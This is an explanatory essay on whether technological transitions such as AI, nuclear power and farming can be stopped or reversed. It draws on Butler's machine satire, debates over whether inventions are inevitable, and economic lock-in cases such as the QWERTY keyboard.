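# Can a technological transition be stopped or reversed, and does it make sense to say afterwards that it should have been?

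## What does it mean to say a technology should have been stopped?

A technological transition is a change in which a society comes to depend on a new technology or family of technologies. Farming and fossil-fuelled industry are past examples, and many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be the next. Writers on technology have long disagreed about how much choice societies have in such changes. Some hold that nobody can halt a transition once it is underway, while others say that somebody should have halted a past one. Quite often the same person makes both claims, which are hard to reconcile because it is odd to blame people for failing to do what nobody could do.

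On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist, had signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines descend from one another as animals do, with usefulness to people playing the part of natural selection, and that in time they will hold supremacy over the world. He therefore proposed destroying every machine immediately. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done", and that people have raised a race of beings they lack the power to destroy and have come to accept their bondage.

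It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. He admitted in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 that he first worked the idea out "for mere fun", and that he put it into a novel to show how easily a little ingenuity makes an absurd proposition plausible. But the reasoning is worth examining whatever he intended, because other people use it seriously.

Butler's sentence claims both that nobody can destroy the machines now and that people missed a chance to do so, since the harm is "already" done and there must have been a time before it. He presents the first claim as proof of the second, but it could be impossible to destroy the machines in 1863 whether or not people ever had the chance. Perhaps they could have destroyed them in 1763 and didn't. Or perhaps they never could have, in which case humanity has suffered a misfortune but made no mistake.

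### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a technology unstoppable may have any of these in mind:

- Someone was bound to invent it.
- Nobody could have halted it once it was underway.
- Nobody can undo society's dependence on it now.
- Its effects will last for ever.

The claim about invention is associated with technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices barely alter, and that this course shapes society. The other three claims do not depend on that theory. Each of the four can be true while the rest are false. A single possible case is enough to show that one claim does not entail another, so most of the examples can be hypothetical.

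Suppose a dozen workshops are all within a year of building the same noisy engine for private carts. If any one of them held back, another would build it. Simultaneous invention like this is the usual evidence that a technology is inevitable. But towns ban the engine in its first summer, its few owners go back to their horses, and ten years later no trace of it remains. The simultaneous work shows only that someone was bound to invent the engine, not that people were bound to keep using it.

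Suppose a lone chemist accidentally discovers a weapon in a field no one else is studying. Two states at war both learn of it. Neither dares to stop production while the other continues, and no third power can make them stop, so nobody can halt the technology. After the war, the two states dismantle the whole stock, and the ingredients decay harmlessly.

A society can depend on a technology that was not inevitable and can still be reversed. Suppose a town spreads onto a marsh that an engineer has drained with pumps of his own unusual design. Nobody was bound to invent them, and the council could have cancelled the scheme after the first street was built. Today a hundred thousand people live below the water level, and switching off the pumps would flood their homes. Yet if the inhabitants gradually left over two centuries, the marsh would return to its original state.

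Nuclear power shows that a technology's effects can outlast its use. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) counts Italy and Germany among the countries that abandoned nuclear power, and says the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima led them to do so. Both countries were able to stop using the technology and live without it. But long-lived waste stays hazardous for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle, which is longer than any state has lasted. The waste would be just as dangerous whether the invention of the reactor was inevitable or a fluke.

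Keeping the claims apart matters in practice because people tend to use evidence for one to support another. A historian who shows that several inventors were racing to build the same device has shown something about its invention, but not whether a legislature could have banned its use.

### What reversal involves

Bergen considers a technology reversible if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. Italy and Germany met the first condition but, with regard to the waste, did not meet the second.

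Undoing a technology's effects can even conflict with keeping the option to abandon it. A process called partitioning and transmutation, still under development when Bergen wrote, could in theory cut the time that nuclear waste stays dangerous to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. That would make the effects much easier to undo, but it would also require extensive and complex plants. A country that built them might face lock-in, where leaving a technology costs more the more widely it has been adopted. Bergen is also wary of counting compensation as reversal. A community that lives beside a waste site may be owed money, but paying it doesn't remove the waste.

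On this account, reversibility depends on what people are able to do, so it is not a fixed property of the hardware. The same reactor may be fairly easy to abandon in one country and very hard to abandon in another, with degrees in between. A transition could then be defined as irreversible when returning to the earlier state, in the respects that matter, is impossible or would require sacrifices that nobody able to reverse it would accept. Anyone who calls a transition irreversible therefore needs to specify for whom, when, in which respects, and what sacrifices reversing it would require.

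Whether a technology could have been stopped can depend on who was trying to stop it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts as possible whatever our own efforts might bring about, which in a sense includes what our friends can bring about. A single town cannot end a country's use of coal, but a government perhaps can, and several governments together may manage what none could alone. What is possible also depends on the date, since waste that nobody could treat in 2017 may be treatable later.

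Cost and respect are the hard ones, and Butler's fiction helps show why. In *The Machines*, a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), an imaginary treatise warns that suddenly withdrawing steam power would not return people to their position before steam, because machines have allowed the population to grow. Taking the machines away would be like doubling the population overnight without any more food. The people of Erewhon still destroy every invention of the preceding 271 years, a figure they agree on only after arguing for several years over whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen. Butler's imagined objector of 1863 had called this impossible. In the novel it is possible, but civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

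Whether the Erewhonians reversed their transition depends on what we compare. They returned to an earlier set of machines but did not regain the peace and security of life before the newer ones. Real reversals are often partial too. France spent some twenty-five years on nuclear development before its state electricity company, EDF, came to favour the pressurized water reactor over the gas-graphite type. Bergen treats the French case as a partial reversal because the country gave up one kind of reactor but kept nuclear power, which went on to supply more than three quarters of its electricity.

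The earlier state that someone wants back may also never have existed. Butler raised this objection to his own argument in 1865, in a reply that his *Canterbury Pieces* reprints alongside the original letter. He wrote that machines are extra limbs and that people are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". A human race without tools would hardly be human. If that is right, it defeats the proposal to destroy every machine, but not a proposal to give up steam and keep the plough, because people once lived that way.

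The definition refers to a cost that no agent *would* bear, which is different from a cost that no agent *could* bear. Butler blurs the two in his letter, where he calls the machines "beyond our power to destroy" but also describes people as "acquiescent" in their bondage. The treatise in *Erewhon* gives a clearer example. An engine driver can stop his engine whenever he pleases, but he will only please to do so at the points that others have fixed for him, or when something blocks the line, because he depends on his masters for food and warmth. A whole society might be in the same position, with everyone able to stop and nobody sufficiently motivated to. Calling such a transition irreversible is reasonable as a forecast but much weaker as an excuse, because people who say they would not stop are admitting that they could have.

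### A fork that closes

A branching timeline can show how a technology that is impossible to stop now could have been stopped earlier. The line starts in year 0, when a country has no steam engines, and forks in year 10. On one branch, the government bans the engine and it never comes into use. On the other, the government does nothing and engines spread. This second branch keeps dividing, and for a while some of its offshoots still lead to a country without engines. By year 40, none of them do. The branches that continue from there differ in how many engines the country has and whether the state taxes or owns them, but all of them have engines.

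In year 50 on the branch with engines, one person can correctly say "nobody can stop this now" while another correctly says "we could have stopped it in year 10." Let S(*t*) be the statement that at least one branch leading on from time *t* is free of the technology. "Nobody can stop it now" means that S(*t*) is false at present, while "nobody could ever have stopped it" means that S(*t*) is false for every time up to and including the present. The second claim entails the first, but not the reverse, because S(*t*) can be true in year 10 and false in year 50.

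If the timeline had no fork in year 10, so that every branch from year 0 onwards led to engines, the possible futures from year 50 would be exactly the same. Butler's inference therefore fails, because to learn whether there was a missed chance, one has to look back at what people were in a position to do at the time.

Aristotle makes the same point about individuals. A man who ruins his health by ignoring his doctors cannot become well by wishing it, just as nobody can call back a stone after throwing it, but each could have acted differently beforehand. Aristotle uses these examples to argue that we may hold people responsible for conditions they can no longer change. In each example, the person who regrets the outcome is the one who caused it. A technological transition usually results from the actions of many people, most of whom have died by the time anyone objects. The comparison therefore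 shows that an irreversible outcome may once have been avoidable, but it leaves open the question of responsibility.

Determinism about human action gives no special reason to think that *technologies* are unstoppable. A determinist may object that the timeline never forks because, as the treatise in *Erewhon* argues, whatever a person does is the only thing that could have happened at that moment, given everything that has acted upon him. But if that rules out the fork in year 10, it rules out every other fork too, including a burglar's choice between breaking in and staying at home. Butler's imaginary author also doesn't conclude that effort is pointless. He remarks that people throw water on a burning house because they can rely on what water does to fire, and he goes on to urge his country to destroy its machines. The branches can be read simply as what would follow from each decision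 an agent might take, whether or not that decision had causes. Technological determinism is a different and more specific doctrine, which holds that even if people had decided otherwise, they would have ended up in much the same place.

### What a retrospective judgement has to supply

"Steam should have been stopped" is hardly a claim as it stands. A fuller version, set in Erewhon, is that the government should have forbidden any more steam engines when only a dozen were at work, that the country would then have kept a population it could feed without them, and that this would have been better because people would have remained masters of their own work. This version can be disputed because it specifies an agent, a time, an act, an alternative history and a standard of evaluation. If any one of these is missing, it is unclear what would count for or against the judgement, and each raises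 a question of its own.

When people say a technology should have been stopped, the detail they most often leave out is who should have stopped it, usually by saying "we". Butler addresses his call to "the well-wisher of his species", who is nobody in particular. A ban requires someone who can decide on it and carry it out, and a scattered population with no way to make collective decisions may be unable to do so. So it matters who, if anyone, could have stopped a given transition.

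The time has to be one at which that agent could still have stopped or reversed the transition. The timeline above shows the fork closing in a particular year for simplicity, but in real cases the point of no return, after which no available agent can still stop or reverse a transition, may not be a precise moment. Aristotle makes a similar point about character, saying that we control its beginnings, but its gradual progress is no more obvious than that of an illness.

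Stopping a technology that is within reach means deciding not to develop it, not to deploy it, or to give it up. These choices differ a good deal in difficulty, and what societies have managed in the past is the best guide to which of them was realistic.

The alternative history is an account of what would have happened if the technology had been stopped. If a neighbouring country would have built the same engines a year later and sold them across the border, the ban would have delayed them by only a year. The claim that someone was bound to invent the technology therefore most weakens the case for saying it should have been stopped at this point in the argument. The pressures that make a technology hard to abandon matter here too, since whoever stops it at one time may not be able to keep it stopped.

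Whether a technology should have been stopped depends on the standard used to judge it, as Butler's letter shows. He grants that people under the machines would continue to exist, even improve, and probably be better off than they are now, much as horses and dogs do well under a kind master. If the standard is welfare, then by his own account there is no case for destroying the machines. His call for war makes sense only on some other standard, such as freedom or the standing of the human race. The people who later judge the transition will also have grown up among the machines, and that life may well have shaped what they count as better.

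## Are technologies bound to be invented?

If someone was bound to invent a technology, others could only have delayed it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who are themselves building a technology, make the fullest recent argument for this kind of inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and write that people may put barriers in its way but the water will still reach the valley floor.

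Their company, Mechanize, works towards the full automation of the economy, and their essay closes with a job advertisement for software engineers. They stand to gain if talented people believe that automation will come with or without them. That is a reason to check each step of the argument, but it doesn't show that any step is wrong. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
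2. Once those earlier technologies exist, the new one soon follows, often from several inventors who know nothing of each other.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. When a technology gives its users a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else provides, attempts to prevent it fail, though they may delay it.
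5. So humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever it chooses now.
6. AI that can fully replace human workers would give such an advantage.
7. So someone will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to begin.

Few people would dispute that technologies depend on earlier ones, but this only limits what is possible at a given time. Telescopes need lenses, for example, but people who have lenses won't necessarily make telescopes. The argument's other premises have to establish that people will invent what has become possible.

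### What the lists of simultaneous inventions count

Barnett and colleagues' examples of simultaneous invention include the modern method of smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered independently in 1886. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an online summary of their paper. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reports that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to be the one who had applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

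Ogburn and Thomas counted only successes that more than one person achieved. Their list leaves out inventions with a single inventor, so nobody can work out from it how common simultaneous invention is. It also leaves out everything that nobody pursued. A useful device that was feasible in 1850 but never occurred to anyone would have left no record for them to find, so the list would be the same however many such devices there were.

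Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) cautioned that the inevitability of a discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. Merton argued that if funders supported fewer and fewer people to work on a problem, its solution might be far from inevitable, at least for a time, which suggests that cutting funding could delay a discovery.

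Merton thought that most discoveries with a single discoverer were ones that others would have made if that person hadn't made them first. One of his arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, was that scientists would hardly worry so much about priority unless they had rivals close behind. He could also point to Henry Cavendish, since many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and other people made them again, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Such cases are good evidence that some discoveries would be made even without their first discoverer. But assuming this of every solitary discovery rules out any counterexample, so it is better to measure how often someone else would have made the discovery.

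Researchers who study a whole body of work, rather than a list of famous simultaneous discoveries, find low rates of independent discovery. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several such studies. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a researcher had about a 2.5% chance of someone else publishing first on any given project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared databank, more than one team had independently worked out 2.9% of the proteins. For American patents, formal disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of 0.02%.

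Clancy uses figures like these to estimate what would happen if a discoverer had given up. If someone else has a constant chance *p* of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After twenty years, that chance is 54–67% if *p* is 2–3%, and 12% if *p* is 10%. Clancy thinks 10% may be more accurate for ideas that people can see will matter, because these attract far more researchers. He suggests that losing any one discoverer would not deprive us of the central ideas in human knowledge, but could deprive us of more peripheral ones. The ideas that depend most on a single discoverer are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

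A count of famous inventions partly supports this. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. He found more than one effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72, or 38% of the total. His definition of an effort is generous. It includes Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor, although Lilienfeld probably never built the device and almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials he had. Even so, Potter's figures are well below what the legal scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which is that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Part of the gap may be due to lost records, since unsuccessful rivals leave fewer traces. Potter's sample also excludes inventions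 nobody pursued, because he began with ones that changed history.

It is also doubtful that inventions appear soon after they become possible. In a passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who found that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. The delay was shorter for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power it needed became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

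### Societies that had no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nonetheless had in common, including irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies. They take this as evidence that societies have little freedom in how they develop.

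Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the same comparison shows how much can differ. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago is unconvinced, because people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Barnett and colleagues pick out similarities and Drago picks out exceptions, but neither side has counted cases systematically. Drago's exceptions are enough to refute a strict law, but not a strong tendency.

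More systematic evidence comes from periods when war or politics divided scientists into separate camps. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of their papers suggest that the two sides worked on increasingly different topics as the war went on. The Cold War divided mathematicians for longer. After it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Both cases concern research, and technologies with an obvious military or commercial use may well diverge less. Clancy also says he cannot judge how much the most important mathematics differed.

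Drago anticipates the objection that he looks at too short a period, since Mexico City is now full of cars. He answers that this confuses invention with diffusion. Cars spread to Mexico from elsewhere, so their presence there doesn't show that the Aztecs would have invented them. That seems right, but if a technology that one society invents will reach all the others anyway, it hardly matters how many would have invented it alone.

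### Competition selects the adopters

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed that military and economic competition eliminates societies that go without an advantageous technology, or pressures them into adopting it. He calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Suppose that three neighbouring kingdoms learn of a furnace that makes cheaper and better steel. Two of them build it, but the third refuses, perhaps because the furnaces would strip its forests. The first two can now equip larger armies and sell cheaper tools, so the third eventually copies them, becomes dependent on them or loses a war to them. A century later, every surviving kingdom has the furnace, though their rulers may all regret the loss of the forests.

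Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports part of this. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when states compete more intensely.

Dafoe's mechanism explains how societies could converge without anyone wanting the result. It also explains why historians who study a single workshop or laboratory see many choices, while those who compare whole societies over centuries see few. But it concerns which technologies societies end up using, so it doesn't show that anyone was bound to invent the furnace. It favours whatever makes a society stronger, whether or not life in it improves. The pressure also depends on how fiercely societies compete. Keller, who largely accepts technological determinism, points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that the Amish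 still exist, although less efficient societies would have been conquered in a feudal age. The Amish live inside a state that defends them, so they can refuse tractors without fear of invasion.

Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on competition being so fierce that no ban on a really advantageous technology can hold. They set aside nuclear power because it has substitutes, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test. They also give three other examples. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but failed to curb the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but its efforts collapsed within five years.

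These three examples don't show what Barnett and colleagues need them to show. Each government was trying to keep a technology in approved hands, not to do without it, while others wanted it too. The monarchs licensed presses, British factories ran on the machinery that Britain would not export, and American officials wanted encryption with a back door for themselves. Their failures are good evidence that a single state struggles to contain a useful technology, but they don't show whether several states could agree to forgo one.

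Drago also objects that the argument is unfalsifiable. If a society gives up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantages weren't decisive. This is a real danger, but they could avoid it by specifying in advance what counts as a decisive advantage. Their remarks on cloning partly do this, because people can estimate how long a technology will take to bring benefits before they know whether anyone will develop it.

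### What "eventually" requires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version of the inevitability claim. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

The conjecture is about capabilities, such as being able to fly, rather than particular devices. It does not specify when or in what order capabilities will be developed. It does not apply if development ceases, whether through a collapse or a lasting worldwide decision. But it would be false if humanity permanently refrained from developing one important capability while continuing to develop everything else.

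Let *p*ₜ be the chance that someone develops a capability in year *t*, given that nobody has done so before. The chance that nobody ever develops it is the product of (1 − *p*ₜ) over all years. If *p*ₜ stays at 1%, the chance that the capability is still missing is 37% after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years. If *p*ₜ starts at 10% but halves every year, the chance that nobody ever develops the capability is about 81%. So a technology is nearly certain to arrive eventually if the yearly chance doesn't fade, but if that chance shrinks fast enough, the technology can remain possible forever and never arrive.

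Clancy raises the same uncertainty about his own estimates. The chance of rediscovery might rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or it might fall as the field moves on without it. For a capability that many people want, a rise seems more likely, since its components will probably get cheaper. To last, a ban would therefore have to lower the chance of rediscovery faster than progress elsewhere raises it. This would be hard, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

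### Why timing still matters

Even if the conjecture is true and full automation will arrive one day, choices about it may still matter, just as people have good reason to see a doctor even though everyone dies eventually.

Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible. They also argue that people should hasten automation, because it could bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives. But if arriving ten years earlier could do that much good, timing matters enormously, and they can't also dismiss delay as changing nothing important. They may still be right that delay would be a mistake. Keller worries both that people will die while unions hold up self-driving cars and that societies will have too little time to prepare for advanced AI. Both worries assume that people can affect when a technology arrives and that the timing matters.

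How an inevitable change happens can matter as much as when it happens. Keller compares the British colonies, which were all going to become independent sooner or later. Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who said in 1900 that independence was inevitable would have been right, but would not have addressed how it should happen, which was the most important thing to decide.

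People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago's example is that nobody needs bigger arrows before building bigger shields, so a society that expects better cyberattacks can work on defences first. This strategy is called differential technological development, and Bostrom is one of the writers Drago cites for it. Bostrom can consistently support this strategy and expect humanity to develop every important capability eventually, because that expectation gives him more reason to care which ones come first.

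Drago's main historical case is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price. Cheap solar power became a substitute only after people paid to make it one, which weakens a reply Barnett and colleagues might make, that energy is easy to steer because it has substitutes. Whether a technology offers a *unique* advantage therefore depends partly on earlier choices, although it is taken as given in the premise about bans.

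The form a technology takes isn't fixed either, as the Aztec toys suggest. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg without the upheaval that followed in Europe. Drago wants AI developers to build systems that help people do their jobs instead of replacing them, which is also the business of his company, Workshop Labs. Barnett and colleagues doubt that such systems can compete for long, because a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work, but his case for trying it requires only that the outcome isn't already settled.

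### Who gets there first

A defender of Barnett and colleagues can accept all this about timing, order and form and still deny that any one developer improves matters by holding back. Suppose three laboratories would finish the same system in years 10, 11 and 15. If the first gives up, the second finishes the system in year 11. The first has delayed the system by one year and lost its say in how people use it. If it was the most careful of the three, its restraint has probably made things worse. Delaying the system until year 15 requires the first two laboratories to stop together, and preventing it requires all three to stop, along with anyone who might join them later.

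I think this is the strongest part of the case for inevitability, and simultaneous invention is better evidence for it than for the claim about all technologies.

When many people can see that an invention would be valuable, the second inventor is often close behind the first. The smuggled machinery and the spread of encryption software suggest the same conclusion.

But how close the runner-up is depends on whether the rivals are independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. If Goodyear had given up, Hancock might have had nothing to copy. A leading AI developer may be in Goodyear's position, since its publications and products show others what works. Google, for example, published its research on the transformer,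 the design behind today's language models, although Drago says this was not the most profitable choice. He also argues that few people can advance the field, so where they choose to work could matter a good deal. If so, one laboratory's withdrawal could delay its rivals as well.

Other critics object that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. People have built institutions that let them act together on a larger scale than before, and a civilization that could make and keep collective decisions could choose among technologies. A sceptic can reply that such a change might take centuries, while the technology may take decades. The disagreement is then about which comes first. Even if one careful developer could not justify a delay for its own sake, the delay might be worthwhile if it gave others time to reach an agreement.

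Barnett and colleagues first ask what "we", meaning their company, should build, and then say what humanity will do "whether we like it or not". A small company may well have no options except to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, but governments that can hold one another to an agreement can also choose to stop together.

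## Why is a technology hard to give up once adopted?

An agreement to stop using a technology is harder to carry out once people depend on it. People benefit when their neighbours use it too, and over generations the population may grow too large to feed without it. A country that gives it up may fall behind rivals that keep it. Over time, fewer people remember how to manage without the technology and more people earn their living from it. What would make it easier to give up differs from case to case.

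### Users who gain from other users

Many technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, because makers learn from experience or users can share parts, skills and connections. Economists call this increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how increasing returns can tie an economy to one of two competing technologies, even if that technology got ahead by chance.

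Imagine an island where farmers replace their carts one at a time, each buying either a steam truck or a petrol truck. Half prefer steam, half prefer petrol, and they buy in random order. A farmer values the truck he prefers at 10 and the other at 8. Each earlier purchase of one kind of truck adds 0.1 to the value of that kind, because mechanics get more practice and shops stock more parts. If petrol leads by *L* buyers, then, leaving out what earlier purchases add to both kinds, a farmer who prefers steam values steam at 10 and petrol at 8 + 0.1*L*, so he buys petrol once *L* is greater than 20.

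Once petrol trucks are 21 buyers ahead of steam, everyone buys petrol, and its lead grows with every sale. Steam would have taken over in the same way with the same lead. Until one of them gets that far ahead, the lead goes up or down by one with each sale, like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, and it takes an average of 21², or 441, sales to reach 21 in either direction. Someone who knew every farmer's tastes, but not the order in which they would buy, could predict that one kind of truck would win but not which. This is awkward for technological determinism, because the outcome is open at the start and becomes fixed only later.

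| Petrol's lead | How much more petrol is worth to a farmer who prefers petrol | How much more petrol is worth to a farmer who prefers steam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 |

Once petrol leads by 100, a government that wants steam back must pay more than 8 to each farmer who prefers steam, and more than 12 to each of the others. A payment of 9 would persuade only the farmers who prefer steam. The others would keep buying petrol, so the lead would drift up and down instead of steadily shrinking. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the argument, concluded that small subsidies fail to revive the excluded technology, while large ones can drive out the dominant one.

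Nothing so far suggests that petrol was the worse choice, but Arthur used another example to show that a market can settle on a worse technology. The economic historian Douglas Puffert describes it in *Path Dependence*. Everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person picks A, which makes A better for the second, so nobody ever picks B. A hundred adopters of A get a total of 1,495, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all adopted B.

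### The keyboard dispute

The most famous supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard because his machine's metal typebars kept jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars soon offered more sensible layouts. But touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its teachers used QWERTY machines from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, and new typists learned it because offices used it. Manufacturers could change a layout cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so the main makers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905.

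David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, a 1930s design, would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and made their case in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and, for general readers, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy report, fourteen typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak, while eighteen others given further QWERTY training improved by only 28%. But the experimenters measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which by itself cut the QWERTY group's apparent improvement almost in half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

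Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a 1950s test for the US government's General Services Administration. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed well over 25 four-hour days of training to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who had stayed with QWERTY.

Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, adds that the layout was very good at preventing jams. Typebars were most likely to jam when a typist struck two neighbouring ones in quick succession. Kay found that someone typing out *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would do this about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak and once every 14 with an alphabetical keyboard. This explains why Sholes chose the layout, but not why people still use it on computers, which have no typebars.

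Puffert thinks part of David's account survives. Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim that typing lessons gave QWERTY its lead. The design expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%, although the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite give 2–6% at most. Puffert does accept their claim that switching would cost more than it is worth.

A technology can be hard to give up even when it is perfectly good, so the dispute over which keyboard is best matters little here. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the market made no mistake worth correcting, but their best evidence also shows that typists who switched keyboards each needed more than a hundred hours of practice just to regain their old speed.

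### When users can leave together

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that a market would stay with a worse technology for long, because somebody could profit by moving it to the better one. In Arthur's second example, a firm that owned B could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. The firm would have to give the first twenty adopters about 63 in total to make B as attractive as A, and later adopters would then choose B without a subsidy. If ninety people had already adopted A, the same plan would cost about 380, so the firm would need many more future customers to recover its money. Arthur's model leaves out such firms by assuming that nobody owns either technology.

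Some experimental evidence supports this optimism. Hossain and Morgan, whose results appear in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), had people choose between competing platforms in a laboratory. In sixty runs, the participants never got stuck on the inferior one. But they hadn't spent years learning to use it, so the result is better evidence about coordination than about the difficulty of retraining. Vatiero (2022) reports that evolutionary and institutional economists widely agree that inferior technologies can become locked in.

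Users can sometimes give up a technology together. Puffert writes that North American railways used six track gauges in the 1870s but converged on a common one quite quickly once long-distance traffic grew, partly because independent companies cooperated. Spain waited until its network was large, and the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has kept it from doing so. Railway builders in Spain and elsewhere could hardly have foreseen how much through traffic would develop.

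All these people swapped one technology for another, which is easier than doing without. Increasing returns can also stop people from giving a technology up. Puffert describes farmers who would like to rely on predatory insects instead of chemical pesticides. Spray drifts across from neighbouring fields and kills the predators, so a farmer who stops spraying alone gets little benefit. All the farms in the area have to change together, and where there are many, persuading everyone often takes too much effort.

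### Populations that outgrow the old way of life

The imaginary treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* warned against suddenly withdrawing steam power, because the population had grown with it. People depend much more on farming. The population density of foragers varied widely with climate, but a typical estimate is one person per ten square kilometres, and few foraging peoples exceeded one person per square kilometre. At the typical density, the Earth's roughly 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land could support 13 million foragers. It might support 130 million if all of it, deserts included, were as rich in wild food as the best fishing coasts. About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, so even on the generous estimate, a sudden return to foraging would starve more than 98% of them.

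Farmers get far more food from the same ground. Cereal yields worldwide average about four tonnes per hectare, and a person living on grain alone would need roughly a quarter of a tonne a year, so a square kilometre could feed about 1,600 people. Cropland actually supports closer to 500 people per square kilometre, partly because farm animals eat much of the grain.

This dependence can build up without anyone choosing it. For example, a village of 100 people might take up farming in a valley with enough wild food for 150, and then grow by 0.1% a year. In the first year, everyone could go back to foraging. The village gains only a handful of people over a lifetime, so nobody has much reason to worry. After about 400 years it has more than 150 people, and some would starve if they all went back. By then they have probably also cleared the woods where their ancestors gathered food.

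Later farming techniques have deepened the dependence. By common estimates, about half of the people alive today eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, which manufacturers have produced on an industrial scale only since 1913. If the world kept its farms but suddenly gave up the fertilizer, it would still face famine.

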